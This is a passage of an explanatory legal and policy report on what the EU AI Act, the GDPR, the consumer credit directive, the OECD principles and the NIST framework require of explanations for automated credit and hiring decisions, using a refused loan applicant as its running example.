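*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), which also discussed the proposal, called Article 13(1) "compliance-oriented", meaning that a system must be explainable enough for the provider, and if necessary the authorities, to evaluate whether it conforms. That mostly supports Schnurr, since an authority can evaluate much from documents and test results without knowing why the bank refused one woman. It also exposes a gap, because the Section 3 obligations that determine how much transparency a provider owes don't include the Article 86 duty to answer an affected person. Read literally, Article 13(1) may not oblige the vendor to give the bank what it needs to answer her, so the bank would do well to require this in the contract.

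The stricter reading relies more on Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, than on Article 13. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), another analysis of the proposal, argued that understanding a particular output will generally require a local explanation, so the Act may require one indirectly. Moreira and colleagues, who worked from the adopted text, take a position in between. They think the instructions for use needn't contain local explanations, because the provider writes the instructions before the system has scored anyone. They see explaining the output as a separate obligation under Article 14 that arises once the system is in use.

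The wording of Article 13 favours Schnurr. The general duty is to enable deployers to "interpret" the output, while "explain" appears only in point (iv), after "where applicable". That qualifier would have no purpose if every high-risk system had to explain every output. A deployer can also interpret a score without knowing what produced it. An officer who knows that about 12 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.12 default understands what the number means, even if she doesn't know why this applicant received it. Recital 72, which Schnurr quotes, also describes the aim in general terms: deployers should understand how the system works and know its strengths and limitations.

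His claim that general information helps people infer the reasons for a specific output is much less convincing. It is true of a scorecard, but with a model made of several hundred boosted trees, the officer would learn almost nothing from a description of the training method and a page of test results about why this woman scored 0.12 and not 0.08. General documentation is therefore enough for a black box only if the officer can do her job without knowing the reasons for a score.

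Article 13(1) requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. A loan officer often can't do this with general documentation alone. If one of the applicant's missed payments was the bank's own error, she can judge how far to discount the score only if she knows how much that payment contributed. Similarly, a recruiter needs to know what lowered a candidate's score to decide whether it reflects a lack of skills or an unusual CV. Where people review individual cases, the stricter reading gives the more sensible result, and a vendor that supplied only general documentation would be taking a real risk. Schnurr's exception for particular uses could also cover these cases, although he doesn't name lending as one of them. No court has had to decide the question because the duties don't apply yet.

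### What standards will settle, and when

Harmonised standards could reduce this uncertainty. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees would have to show what is wrong. Providers don't have to follow the standards, but if they don't, Annex IV requires them to describe in detail how they met the requirements by other means. If no suitable standard is available, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

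The logging standard, prEN 18229-1, is still a draft. CEN submitted it to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties start for credit and hiring systems. The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, matters more for explanations, and it was also a draft on 3 November 2026, according to VDE's *Transparency requirements for high-risk AI systems* (2026). Even when finished, it may not resolve the dispute, because CEN-CENELEC's summary of the *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as "not specific to any particular sector". Schnurr's approach needs standards that specify separately for lenders, employers and schools when individual explanations are necessary.

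The numbering is confusing because the committee has reorganised the drafts. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) listed logging, transparency and human oversight as part 1, and accuracy and robustness as part 2. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed logging, transparency and human oversight as separate parts. An article from early 2026 that mentions prEN 18229-2 is probably about accuracy.

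The draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, failed to win enough support from national members in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, but Portail Qualité listed it as published by July. The standard won't create a presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

Vendors can meanwhile consult international documents. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, a technical specification, describes objectives and approaches for making machine-learning models and AI systems explainable and interpretable. ISO's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) classifies the information that different groups need about a system, and Schnurr suggested building on it when it was still a draft. These documents can help a vendor decide what to write, but following TS 6254 does not give the vendor a presumption of conformity with the Act.

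The European Commission's guidance is also late. In its November 2025 omnibus proposal, the Commission described further guidance as "under preparation". Its guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements don't appear to have come out by early December 2026, and the draft it published in May covers only which systems are high-risk.

### Does the type of model matter?

Articles 11 to 13 and Annex IV neither require an interpretable model nor prohibit a black box. Even on the stricter reading, a provider could use a black box if its post-hoc explanations let the officer understand individual scores. Moreira and colleagues prefer transparent models where the reasons have to convince both the person deciding and the person affected. They accept opaque models with explanation tools, provided regulators treat the tool as part of the system and verify its quality, because a false explanation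 may do more damage than none. This seems right under Article 13 too, since an officer who relies on false reasons hasn't interpreted the output.

An interpretable model makes some of the work easier. A scorecard vendor can use the same points table to describe the general logic in the technical file, help officers interpret each score, and reconstruct old decisions from the logs. A black-box vendor that wants to offer individual reasons needs a separate explanation method, evidence that its explanations are faithful to the model, and a description of when the method fails. The rest of the paperwork, including documentation of the data, tests, risks, cybersecurity and performance for different groups, is much the same for both.

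However, a points table reveals the whole model, so a vendor that sells scorecards may not want to give customers the table, and Article 13 doesn't expressly require it to. Accuracy could also be a problem for scorecards. Schnurr proposes judging whether a system is accurate enough under Article 15 partly by comparing it with established AI systems that do the same task. If boosted trees became the norm in lending and predicted default clearly better, a scorecard might struggle to meet that benchmark.

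How much work the scorecard saves therefore depends mostly on the disputed question of whether the Act requires individual outputs to be understandable. If general documentation is enough, the scorecard saves a few pages of it. If officers must be able to understand each score, the scorecard's vendor has little left to do after printing the table, while the vendor of a black-box model still has to show that its explanations are true.

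## What a person must be told about an automated decision in the EU

The refused applicant has rights under the AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, since November 2026, new rules on consumer credit. The AI Act does not entitle her to see the documents that a provider writes for banks and authorities. The three sets of rules overlap, and the Act's right to an explanation applies only where no other EU law already grants one, so most of what a bank must tell her could come from outside the Act.

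### Telling people that a system is in use

An applicant who doesn't know that a model scored her has no reason to ask about it. Article 26(11) of the Act therefore requires deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III to tell people that a system is being used to make or help make decisions about them. A bank must notify loan applicants even if a loan officer makes the final decision, and even if the bank approves the loan.

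Recital 93 adds that the notice should include the system's purpose and the type of decision it makes, and mention the right to an explanation. A few sentences on the application form would probably be enough. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Like the other deployer duties, these start on 2 December 2027.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that people should be able to spot and report breaches such as a missing notice. Complaints go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

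### Article 86, phrase by phrase

Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, but only if the decision meets several conditions. The European Commission publishes the amended text as AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

The deployer must have taken the decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. This condition fits a bank that runs its own model better than one that buys a score from a credit agency. The agency uses the system but doesn't decide on the loan, while the bank decides but could argue that it only bought a number.

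The output can be one of several bases for the decision. A loan officer who reads the score, looks at the rest of the file and then refuses the loan has still used the output. Recital 171 is narrower, referring to decisions based "mainly" on the output, a word the article doesn't use. Recitals help courts interpret an article but can't change it, so a bank would be unwise to withhold an explanation just because the score was one of three things its officer considered.

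The system must also be on the Annex III list, which includes credit, hiring, education and public benefits. Systems under point 2 of the list, which covers critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply, don't qualify.

The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect her similarly significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The test for significance is objective. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, predicts that courts will interpret this requirement like the nearly identical words in the GDPR, where automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example.

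The condition about harm to her rights, by contrast, depends on what the applicant believes. If she thinks the bank discriminated against her, the text doesn't require her to prove it. Demanding proof would make little sense when she doesn't yet know why the bank refused her. AlgoSoc treats this condition as a way to filter out trivial systems, such as tools for indexing documents, and that seems right.

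If the conditions are met, the deployer must explain two things, the first of which is the "role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure". For the loan, the bank would have to say that a model estimated the applicant's probability of default, and whether the software then refused her automatically or an officer decided. If an officer decided, the bank should also say how free the officer was to disagree with the model. A bank can describe the role of a black-box model as easily as that of a scorecard.

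The deployer must also explain "the main elements of the decision taken". These can differ from the reasons for the model's output. The bank's cut-off, for instance, is a main element even though it isn't part of the model. If the officer refused her because a payslip looked altered, that was the main element, and the score may hardly have mattered.

It is less clear how much the bank has to explain about the score itself. According to recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. If the bank said only that the main element was a score above the cut-off, the applicant would have nothing to dispute. So where the score determined the decision, the facts that most affected the score should count as main elements too. Schnurr's argument that general documentation will often be enough is weakest here, because Article 86 concerns a decision about one person.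 The bank does not have to list every small influence, though, because Article 86 covers only the "main" elements.

Paragraph 2 removes the right where EU or national law provides an exception or restriction. A government might use this to keep a police or border-control system confidential. National exceptions must comply with EU law, which limits how broad they can be.

Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC, in a footnote, takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply at all if the GDPR's right to an explanation does. But the words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 still covers whatever the other law leaves out. For example, the GDPR's explanation concerns automated processing, so Article 86 could still cover an officer's own reasons.

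### What the GDPR adds for automated decisions

The GDPR has applied since 2018 to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to inform people when it obtains their data, whether from them or from another source, and Article 15 lets people ask for information later. For automated decisions, at least those that Article 22 covers, all three articles require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

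Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not the person objects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the applicant have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

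Having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal may not stop a bank's decisions from counting as "solely" automated. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which the defence that humans had been involved mostly failed. Four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems had flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber hadn't heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

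A bank that wants to stay outside Article 22 would need to show that its loan officers have both the necessary authority and the necessary information. An officer who sees only the number 0.12 lacks the information, however much authority the bank gives her.

### When a score is itself a decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, and for years it was unclear which of the two owed the applicant an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice answered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, because of negative information from SCHUFA. She then asked the company for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong.

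SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had considered and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and the court that heard her appeal asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

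The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that scoring people is profiling. The score affected OQ significantly because, according to the German court's findings, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

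The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't owe OQ an explanation. The bank couldn't give her one, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. Article 86 of the AI Act could leave the same gap when a bank buys its scores, but courts may well close it in the same way.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how closely banks follow the score. The same score, from the same formula, could therefore be a decision when it goes to a bank that always follows it, but not when it goes to a bank that treats it as one piece of evidence. This means the agency has to know how its customers use the score before it can know its own duties.

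The ruling's effect on a bank that scores its own applicants is less certain. AlgoSoc reads it as covering any fully automated part of a decision that plays a determining role, which would include a bank's own model. But the argument about the gap concerned three parties, and here the bank already has the information that the applicant wants. The uncertainty may not matter much in practice, because if the bank's officers nearly always follow the score, the applicant can argue, as the Uber drivers did, that the human intervention wasn't meaningful.

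### What the explanation must contain

*SCHUFA* established that a credit agency can owe an explanation but left open what it must say. The CJEU considered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month after a credit agency's automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more than it already had, and lost in October 2019.

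The agency had sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Even this information appeared to be wrong, because it showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The agency supplied nothing new after the 2019 ruling, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, concluded that the agency had done enough.

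CK challenged the city's conclusion, and the Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell her. The expert concluded that it had to disclose at least the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation.

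Instead of adopting this list, the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The controller must concisely explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a form she can easily understand. She must be able to tell which of her data the controller used. The controller has these duties even if the system is complicated.

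The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. CK has a right to give her point of view and contest the decision, and she can't do either properly without understanding why the agency rated her as it did. Most phone customers would learn almost nothing about the agency's method from a formula, even if a statistician could work out nearly all of it.

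The court suggested, as an example, telling the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It said only that the Vienna court could find this sufficient, so other forms of explanation remain possible.

The ruling also dealt with the discrepancy between the two assessments. If the agency had made a second, less favourable profile of CK for the phone company, she had a right to see it, and the agency had to explain how it reached both results. A different part of Article 15 gives people the right to check whether the underlying data are correct. A bank that fully explains its reasoning but won't disclose that it counted two missed payments has therefore not met its duties.

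An interpretable model gives a bank only limited help with these requirements. The bank can't simply send the applicant its points table with her figures filled in. A short table is arguably not a "complex mathematical formula", and many people could follow one, but the bank would be safer if it also explained in plain words which facts counted against her. With an interpretable model, it can take that explanation directly from the calculation.

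The judgment's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" is difficult to meet for a black-box model. If an attribution comes from a surrogate that matches the model poorly, the bank has explained principles it didn't apply, which is a legal failing as well as a technical one. The judgment in effect requires explanations to be faithful to the model, though it doesn't mention faithfulness.

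Counterfactuals avoid much of this problem. The bank can put the changed figures into the real model and see whether the decision changes, without knowing how the model works inside. So even a bank that uses a black box can accurately give the one form of explanation that the CJEU singled out. But a counterfactual isn't enough by itself. If the bank tells the applicant that it would have lent to her with one fewer missed payment, she still doesn't know what other data the model used, and the court requires that she be able to find out.

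### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence was secrecy. The CJEU held that secrecy can limit what a person is told but can't justify telling them nothing. If a controller believes that the information it owes contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much of it the person receives.

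Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state can't decide in advance the outcome of a balancing test that must be carried out case by case. A similar blanket national exemption from Article 86 of the AI Act would probably face the same objection.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a comment published a few days after the judgment, notes that consumers still have no direct access to the weights and describes compulsory disclosure to an authority as a first step. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) instead hopes that companies which prepare a simple explanation can avoid disclosing technical information at all. This seems realistic, because the judgment gives companies a good reason to write clear explanations but very little reason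 to publish their models.

A company that claims secrecy can also make the applicant wait. CK won her case in Austria in 2019 but was still trying to have that decision enforced when the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

### A wider right for consumer loans

The applicant's strongest claim may now come from consumer credit law. Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2023) gives her rights whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This condition is much broader than the GDPR's, which requires a decision based "solely" on automated processing. It is met even when a loan officer considers the score along with other evidence, and the applicant doesn't have to believe that the refusal harmed a fundamental right.

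She can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive groups these rights under "human intervention", so the explanation is meant to be part of a conversation with a person at the lender.

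Even if she doesn't ask, the lender must promptly tell her about the rejection and refer her to debt advice where relevant. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and tell her about her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

The directive also bars lenders from using special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, and from drawing on social networks as an outside source. If a lender honestly names the data it used, the applicant could discover a breach they would otherwise have missed.

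Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Because the rules are in a directive, applicants rely on the national law that implements it, and details may differ between countries. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* considers the Dun & Bradstreet judgment relevant to Article 18. The directive and the GDPR both use the word "logic", so courts are likely to want the same kind of explanation under each.

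Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, argues that the directive needs the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it. For example, when a lender buys a score from an agency, the directive gives the applicant rights against the lender, which may not know how the agency calculated the score. Under SCHUFA, she can also ask the agency for an explanation if the lender relied heavily enough on the score. A lender that wants to answer her itself should have a contract that entitles it to the agency's reasons as well as the score.

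### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 and other parts of the GDPR. This proposal is separate from the omnibus that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, and it had not become law by early December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the European Parliament expected to agree its position in February. The Council and Parliament can start negotiating only after that.

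One change concerns when automation is "necessary" for a contract. At present, the fact that a human could have made the decision equally well can count against a company. According to Turki, under the Commission's text that fact would no longer be enough on its own to show that automation was unnecessary. This would make it easier for a bank to automate its refusals. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

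This change may not be adopted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) found that an early Council compromise appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22.

Another of the Commission's changes could do more damage to explanations, although it covers access requests in general. It would let a company resist a request made for some purpose other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute. Turki describes six Uber drivers who used their access rights to find out how the platform's systems affected their work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose meaningful information about some of those systems. Turki also reports a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the change would make such results harder to achieve. A rejected job candidate who suspects discrimination would face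 a similar difficulty, because she wants the reasons partly to decide whether to sue.

### How much does Article 86 add?

AlgoSoc defends Article 86, but first sets out why it can look redundant alongside the many other rights available. The Commission left the right out of its original proposal for the AI Act because it trusted testing, documentation and human oversight to be enough. The CJEU had already read Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in SCHUFA, and Article 86(3) gives priority to any right that the GDPR provides. Companies may also avoid Article 86 by claiming that their systems fall under the exemption in Article 6(3).

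The argument AlgoSoc made in April 2024 is now stronger. At that time it was still debatable whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since confirmed that it does. The credit directive also now covers most consumer loans.

But AlgoSoc also identifies two gaps in the GDPR that Article 86 could fill. One is decisions that don't involve personal data, such as when software allocates work using anonymised location data. The other, which matters far more for jobs and benefits, is decisions that are only partly automated. For instance, public bodies use algorithms to select people for fraud investigations, and officials then investigate and decide. Hiring often works the same way.

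The table shows roughly how the rights divide, assuming that the AI Act's rules already apply to the system.

| Decision | GDPR explanation | Credit directive | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone refuses a consumer loan | Yes | Yes | Adds little |
| An officer weighs a score with other evidence and refuses a consumer loan | Probably not | Yes | Adds little |
| Software screens out a job application that no recruiter reads | Yes | No | Adds little |
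| A recruiter reads an application and its score, then rejects it | Probably not | No | The main right |

Article 86 therefore matters most where human oversight works. If a recruiter uses her own judgment, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and without Article 86 the candidate would have no EU right to an explanation. The view that Article 86 adds little is fair for lending but wrong for hiring.

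BEUC argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should guide the reading of Article 86 because both concern a "meaningful" explanation. It says the explanation should cover the purpose of the system, the specific personal data and other inputs, how the deployer used them and how the deployer reached the outcome. This is a reasonable reading of "main elements", but the two laws are worded less similarly than BEUC suggests, because the GDPR concerns the logic of the processing while Article 86 concerns the decision.

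BEUC also asks the EU for guidelines that would:

- require deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request
- make a deployer that refuses to explain give its reasons within a short, fixed time
- set out a two-step process in which people first ask for an explanation and then, if it suggests a breach, complain to the market surveillance authority.

The fixed time limit would correct a defect in Article 86, which sets no deadline, whereas the GDPR normally allows a month. A duty to explain decisions without a request goes beyond the text of Article 86, which gives people a right to "obtain" an explanation. Guidelines can encourage unrequested explanations but can't make them mandatory, and BEUC accepts that legislation may be necessary if guidelines don't work.

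Bias is rarely visible in a single refusal, and the "main elements" of a decision hardly include the provider's test results, which are a matter for the market surveillance authority. BEUC's hope that an explanation could reveal biased data or poor validation is therefore the weakest part of its position. An explanation would be more useful if it told the applicant enough about her own case to know whether a complaint is worth making.

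### What a sufficient explanation contains

A bank that doesn't want to work out which law applies to each applicant could write one explanation that satisfies all of them. It would need to contain:

1. The result, and the fact that an AI system or other automated processing contributed to it.
2. The system's role, including what it produced, any cut-off the bank applied, and whether a person could depart from the output.
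3. The personal data behind the decision, with the actual values, so that the applicant can find mistakes.
4. The main reasons for the result in plain words, as they were in the model that the bank actually used, together with any reasons that the officer added.
5. A change in her data that would have led to a different result. No law strictly requires this, but it is the approach that the CJEU suggested.
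6. What the assessment means for her, including any consequences beyond this loan.
7. How to give her point of view, ask for a human review and complain.

Most of these are equally easy to provide with any model. The bank can describe its procedure, list the applicant's data and give her a contact address without knowing how the model produced the score. The type of model matters when the bank gives the reasons for the decision and when it says what change would have led to a different result, particularly if the two seem to disagree.

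Suppose the letter tells the applicant that missed payments were the main reason, but adds that she would have got the loan with slightly less debt. With a scorecard, both can be true, because the factor that lost her the most points isn't always the easiest to change, and an employee can show her this from the points table. With a black-box model, the two statements may come from separate explanation methods. If she asks why they differ, the bank first has to find out whether the model works that way or one of the explanations is wrong.

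## What the OECD principles and the NIST framework ask for

Most of these rights apply only where EU law does. Elsewhere, the best-known texts on explaining AI decisions, including the OECD AI Principles and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, are voluntary. But lawmakers and customers have written parts of these two texts into binding laws and contracts. NIST's guidance also favours interpretable models, which the AI Act does not. In the United States, the strongest duty to explain a refused loan comes from a credit law about fifty years old.

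### The OECD's wording on explanations

Principle 1.3 of the OECD's recommendation covers transparency and explainability. It is addressed to "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including a bank that only deploys one. The information they give should be meaningful, suit the context and be "consistent with the state of art". It has four purposes:

1. People should understand AI systems in general, including what the systems can and can't do.
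2. People should know when they are dealing with one, including at work.
3. "Where feasible and useful", people affected by an output should get plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind it, so that they can understand it.
4. People whom an output harms should get information that lets them challenge it.

The 2019 version had the same four purposes, but it linked plain information on the factors and logic to the person's ability to challenge an outcome, with no condition about feasibility. In May 2024, the member countries moved this information to the third purpose, broadened it to include the sources of the data, and asked for it only "where feasible and useful". The OECD describes the aim as clarifying what AI actors should provide, but the revision partly weakens the applicant's position, because a bank can now reply that a plain account of its model isn't feasible.

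Whether an explanation is feasible depends largely on which model the bank chose. A scorecard can always be explained. A bank that chose a model made of several hundred boosted trees and then called an explanation infeasible would be relying on a difficulty it had created. The phrase "consistent with the state of art" counts against that excuse, at least where an interpretable model would have performed about as well.

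The fourth purpose has no feasibility condition, so a bank that couldn't give a plain account of its model should still give the applicant enough information to dispute the refusal, such as the data it used and a change that would have led to a different result. This is close to what the CJEU requires under the GDPR, although the OECD's version is only a recommendation.

OECD Principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, covers human oversight. AI actors should put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", including against uses outside the system's intended purpose. The 2019 text used the phrase "human determination" instead. Under Principle 1.4, people should also be able, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Neither principle covers what an overseer, such as a loan officer, needs to know about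 an individual output.

### What the OECD says explanations cost

In January 2026, two OECD committees approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), which is also voluntary and sets out how companies can apply the principles. It describes a six-step process for finding and dealing with the harm a company may cause, from writing policies to providing remedies. The advice on explanations is in the third step, on preventing and reducing harm.

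The OECD warns that requiring explainability may make some types of system less accurate, because developers may have to cut the variables down to a number people can understand. Cutting variables could be a poor choice for "complex, high-dimensional problems". The OECD also warns that explanations may weaken privacy or security, and that the added complexity and expense could put small companies at a disadvantage.

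The accuracy warning applies only to making a decision explainable by removing variables from the model. A bank that adds a post-hoc explanation to its boosted trees keeps all the variables, so its predictions stay exactly as good, though it has to build the explanation and check that it is true. The warning is also about complex problems with very many variables, and a loan file with a few dozen facts may not be one. A bank can measure on its own data how much accuracy an interpretable model loses.

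*What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that a slightly less accurate model can be acceptable in high-stakes fields if its decisions are much easier to understand and trust.

The guidance is more practical about what an explanation could contain, suggesting the main factors in the decision, the factors that determined it, or the data and logic behind the result. Another option is to explain why a case that looks similar turned out differently. If a loan applicant knows that a colleague with the same salary got a loan from the same bank, she may want exactly this explanation. With a scorecard, an employee could compare two sets of points line by line, though the bank would have to use an invented or anonymous borrower instead of the colleague.

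A later item in the same step is firmer than Principle 1.3 because it omits the qualifier "where feasible and useful". Companies "should implement mechanisms" to explain automated decisions clearly, especially those that may significantly affect people. The explanation should cover the logic, main parameters and potential outcomes at a level the average user understands. However, the OECD presents the item as a practical example and notes that not every example will suit every situation, so a company could leave it out and still follow the guidance.

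The guidance includes tables that match each step to other frameworks, which should help companies that follow several. The table for this step is a poor guide to what those frameworks say about explanations, because its AI Act entry omits Articles 13, 14 and 86 and its NIST entry omits the whole function that deals with explaining models. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil society network OECD Watch calls the text a useful resource but regrets that it fails to identify many of the risks AI poses to people and the environment.

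### What happened, how, and why

NIST developed its framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable". In NIST's terms, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how a decision was made, and interpretability concerns why it was made.

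For the refused loan, the bank answers "what" by telling the applicant that version 3 of its model gave her a score of 0.12 on a given date and that the software rejected her application. It answers "how" by showing how the model combined her debts, missed payments and time in her job. To answer "why", it has to tell her that her missed payments made her look riskier than the borrowers it accepts, and that 0.12 is an estimated chance of default, not a judgment of her honesty.

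"How" and "why" are hard to separate in practice, since a list of the main factors in the applicant's case partly answers both. The distinction still helps identify what a decision letter lacks. Many refusal notices state only what happened. A technical appendix of model weights may show a statistician how the decision was made, but it doesn't help the applicant understand why.

NIST expects these characteristics to conflict. Its framework mentions trade-offs between interpretability and privacy, and between interpretability and predictive accuracy. For example, a bank could explain why it refused a loan by showing the applicant the records of similar borrowers who defaulted. This would be easy to understand but would expose those borrowers' finances. NIST gives no formula for resolving such conflicts, but says organisations should do so according to the context and the values involved, and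 be open about the decision and able to justify it.

This leaves a bank free to choose boosted trees over a scorecard, provided it can give its reasons. The AI Act's technical file contains a similar record of trade-offs, which an authority can demand to see, but the NIST framework gives nobody outside the bank a right to ask for one. NIST describes the framework as not specific to any sector and "use-case agnostic", which is partly why it sets no threshold for how well a lender or an employer must explain a decision.

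### MEASURE 2.9 and the Playbook

The framework groups its recommended outcomes under four functions: GOVERN (policies and responsibilities), MAP (the system's context and risks), MEASURE (testing and assessment) and MANAGE (acting on the results). Under MEASURE 2.9, the outcome on explanations, an organisation explains, validates and documents its model, and interprets the system's output in the context it identified under MAP.

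The same outcome covers both explanation and validation, which makes sense because a clear explanation of a model that predicts badly is of little use. It also covers interpreting the model's output in context. A bank that mapped its model as a tool for salaried borrowers would have to take that into account when interpreting a self-employed carpenter's score.

NIST publishes a companion Playbook with suggested actions for each outcome. For MEASURE 2.9, they include the following:

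- Use inherently explainable approaches where they are possible or available, such as decision trees, rule-based models and generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression.
- Test explanations before deployment with the people who will use them or be affected by them, and find out whether they are accurate, clear and understandable.
- Check the explanations for properties such as fidelity, consistency and robustness, because they may not accurately summarise a complex system.
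- Document the type of model, its inputs, its training data and its decision thresholds.
- Protect the explanation process from manipulation, and test whether the model changes over time.

The suggestion about inherently explainable approaches is the clearest preference for interpretable models in any of the three instruments. It is milder than Rudin's position because it requires no proof. It also doesn't define "possible", so a bank could argue that a scorecard isn't possible if it predicts default less well. Still, a bank that never tried a scorecard would have trouble claiming to have followed the suggestion.

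NIST doesn't intend the Playbook as a checklist, so a bank can use post-hoc explanations and remain within the framework, but it then has more work to do to check their fidelity, consistency and robustness. Fidelity is another word for faithfulness, and consistency and robustness are aspects of stability. With a scorecard, the bank can confirm all three by redoing a sum. With boosted trees, it needs a test plan and results, and it has to decide how much error in an explanation is too much, because the Playbook doesn't set a limit.

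The item on thresholds is easy to overlook, but it means that the bank's cut-off belongs in the documentation too.

### What the framework expects of human oversight

NIST spreads human oversight over several outcomes. The table lists the main ones, with invented examples for a bank.

| Outcome | What the organisation should have | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3.2 | Policies that define who does what when people and AI systems work together | The loan officer decides, and a senior colleague reviews her overrides each month |
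| MAP 2.2 | Documentation of the system's knowledge limits and of how people will use and oversee its output | A page for officers on the kinds of applicant for whom the score is unreliable |
| MAP 3.5 | Defined, assessed and documented processes for oversight | A written procedure for borderline scores, which the bank tests |
| MEASURE 3.3 | Ways for users and affected people to report problems and appeal | A phone number in the refusal letter, and a count of successful appeals |
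| MANAGE 2.4 | Ways to override or switch off a system that isn't working as intended | A named manager who can suspend the model the same day |

For MAP 3.5, the Playbook suggests training overseers in the system's performance and known limitations, and checking that the model's documentation describes its mechanisms in terms they can interpret. It also suggests evaluating whether the oversight itself is valid and reliable, which is unusually demanding for a voluntary text. A lender following this suggestion would check whether its loan officers catch the model's errors, for instance by slipping cases with known mistakes into their work, rather than only confirming that an officer's name is on each file.

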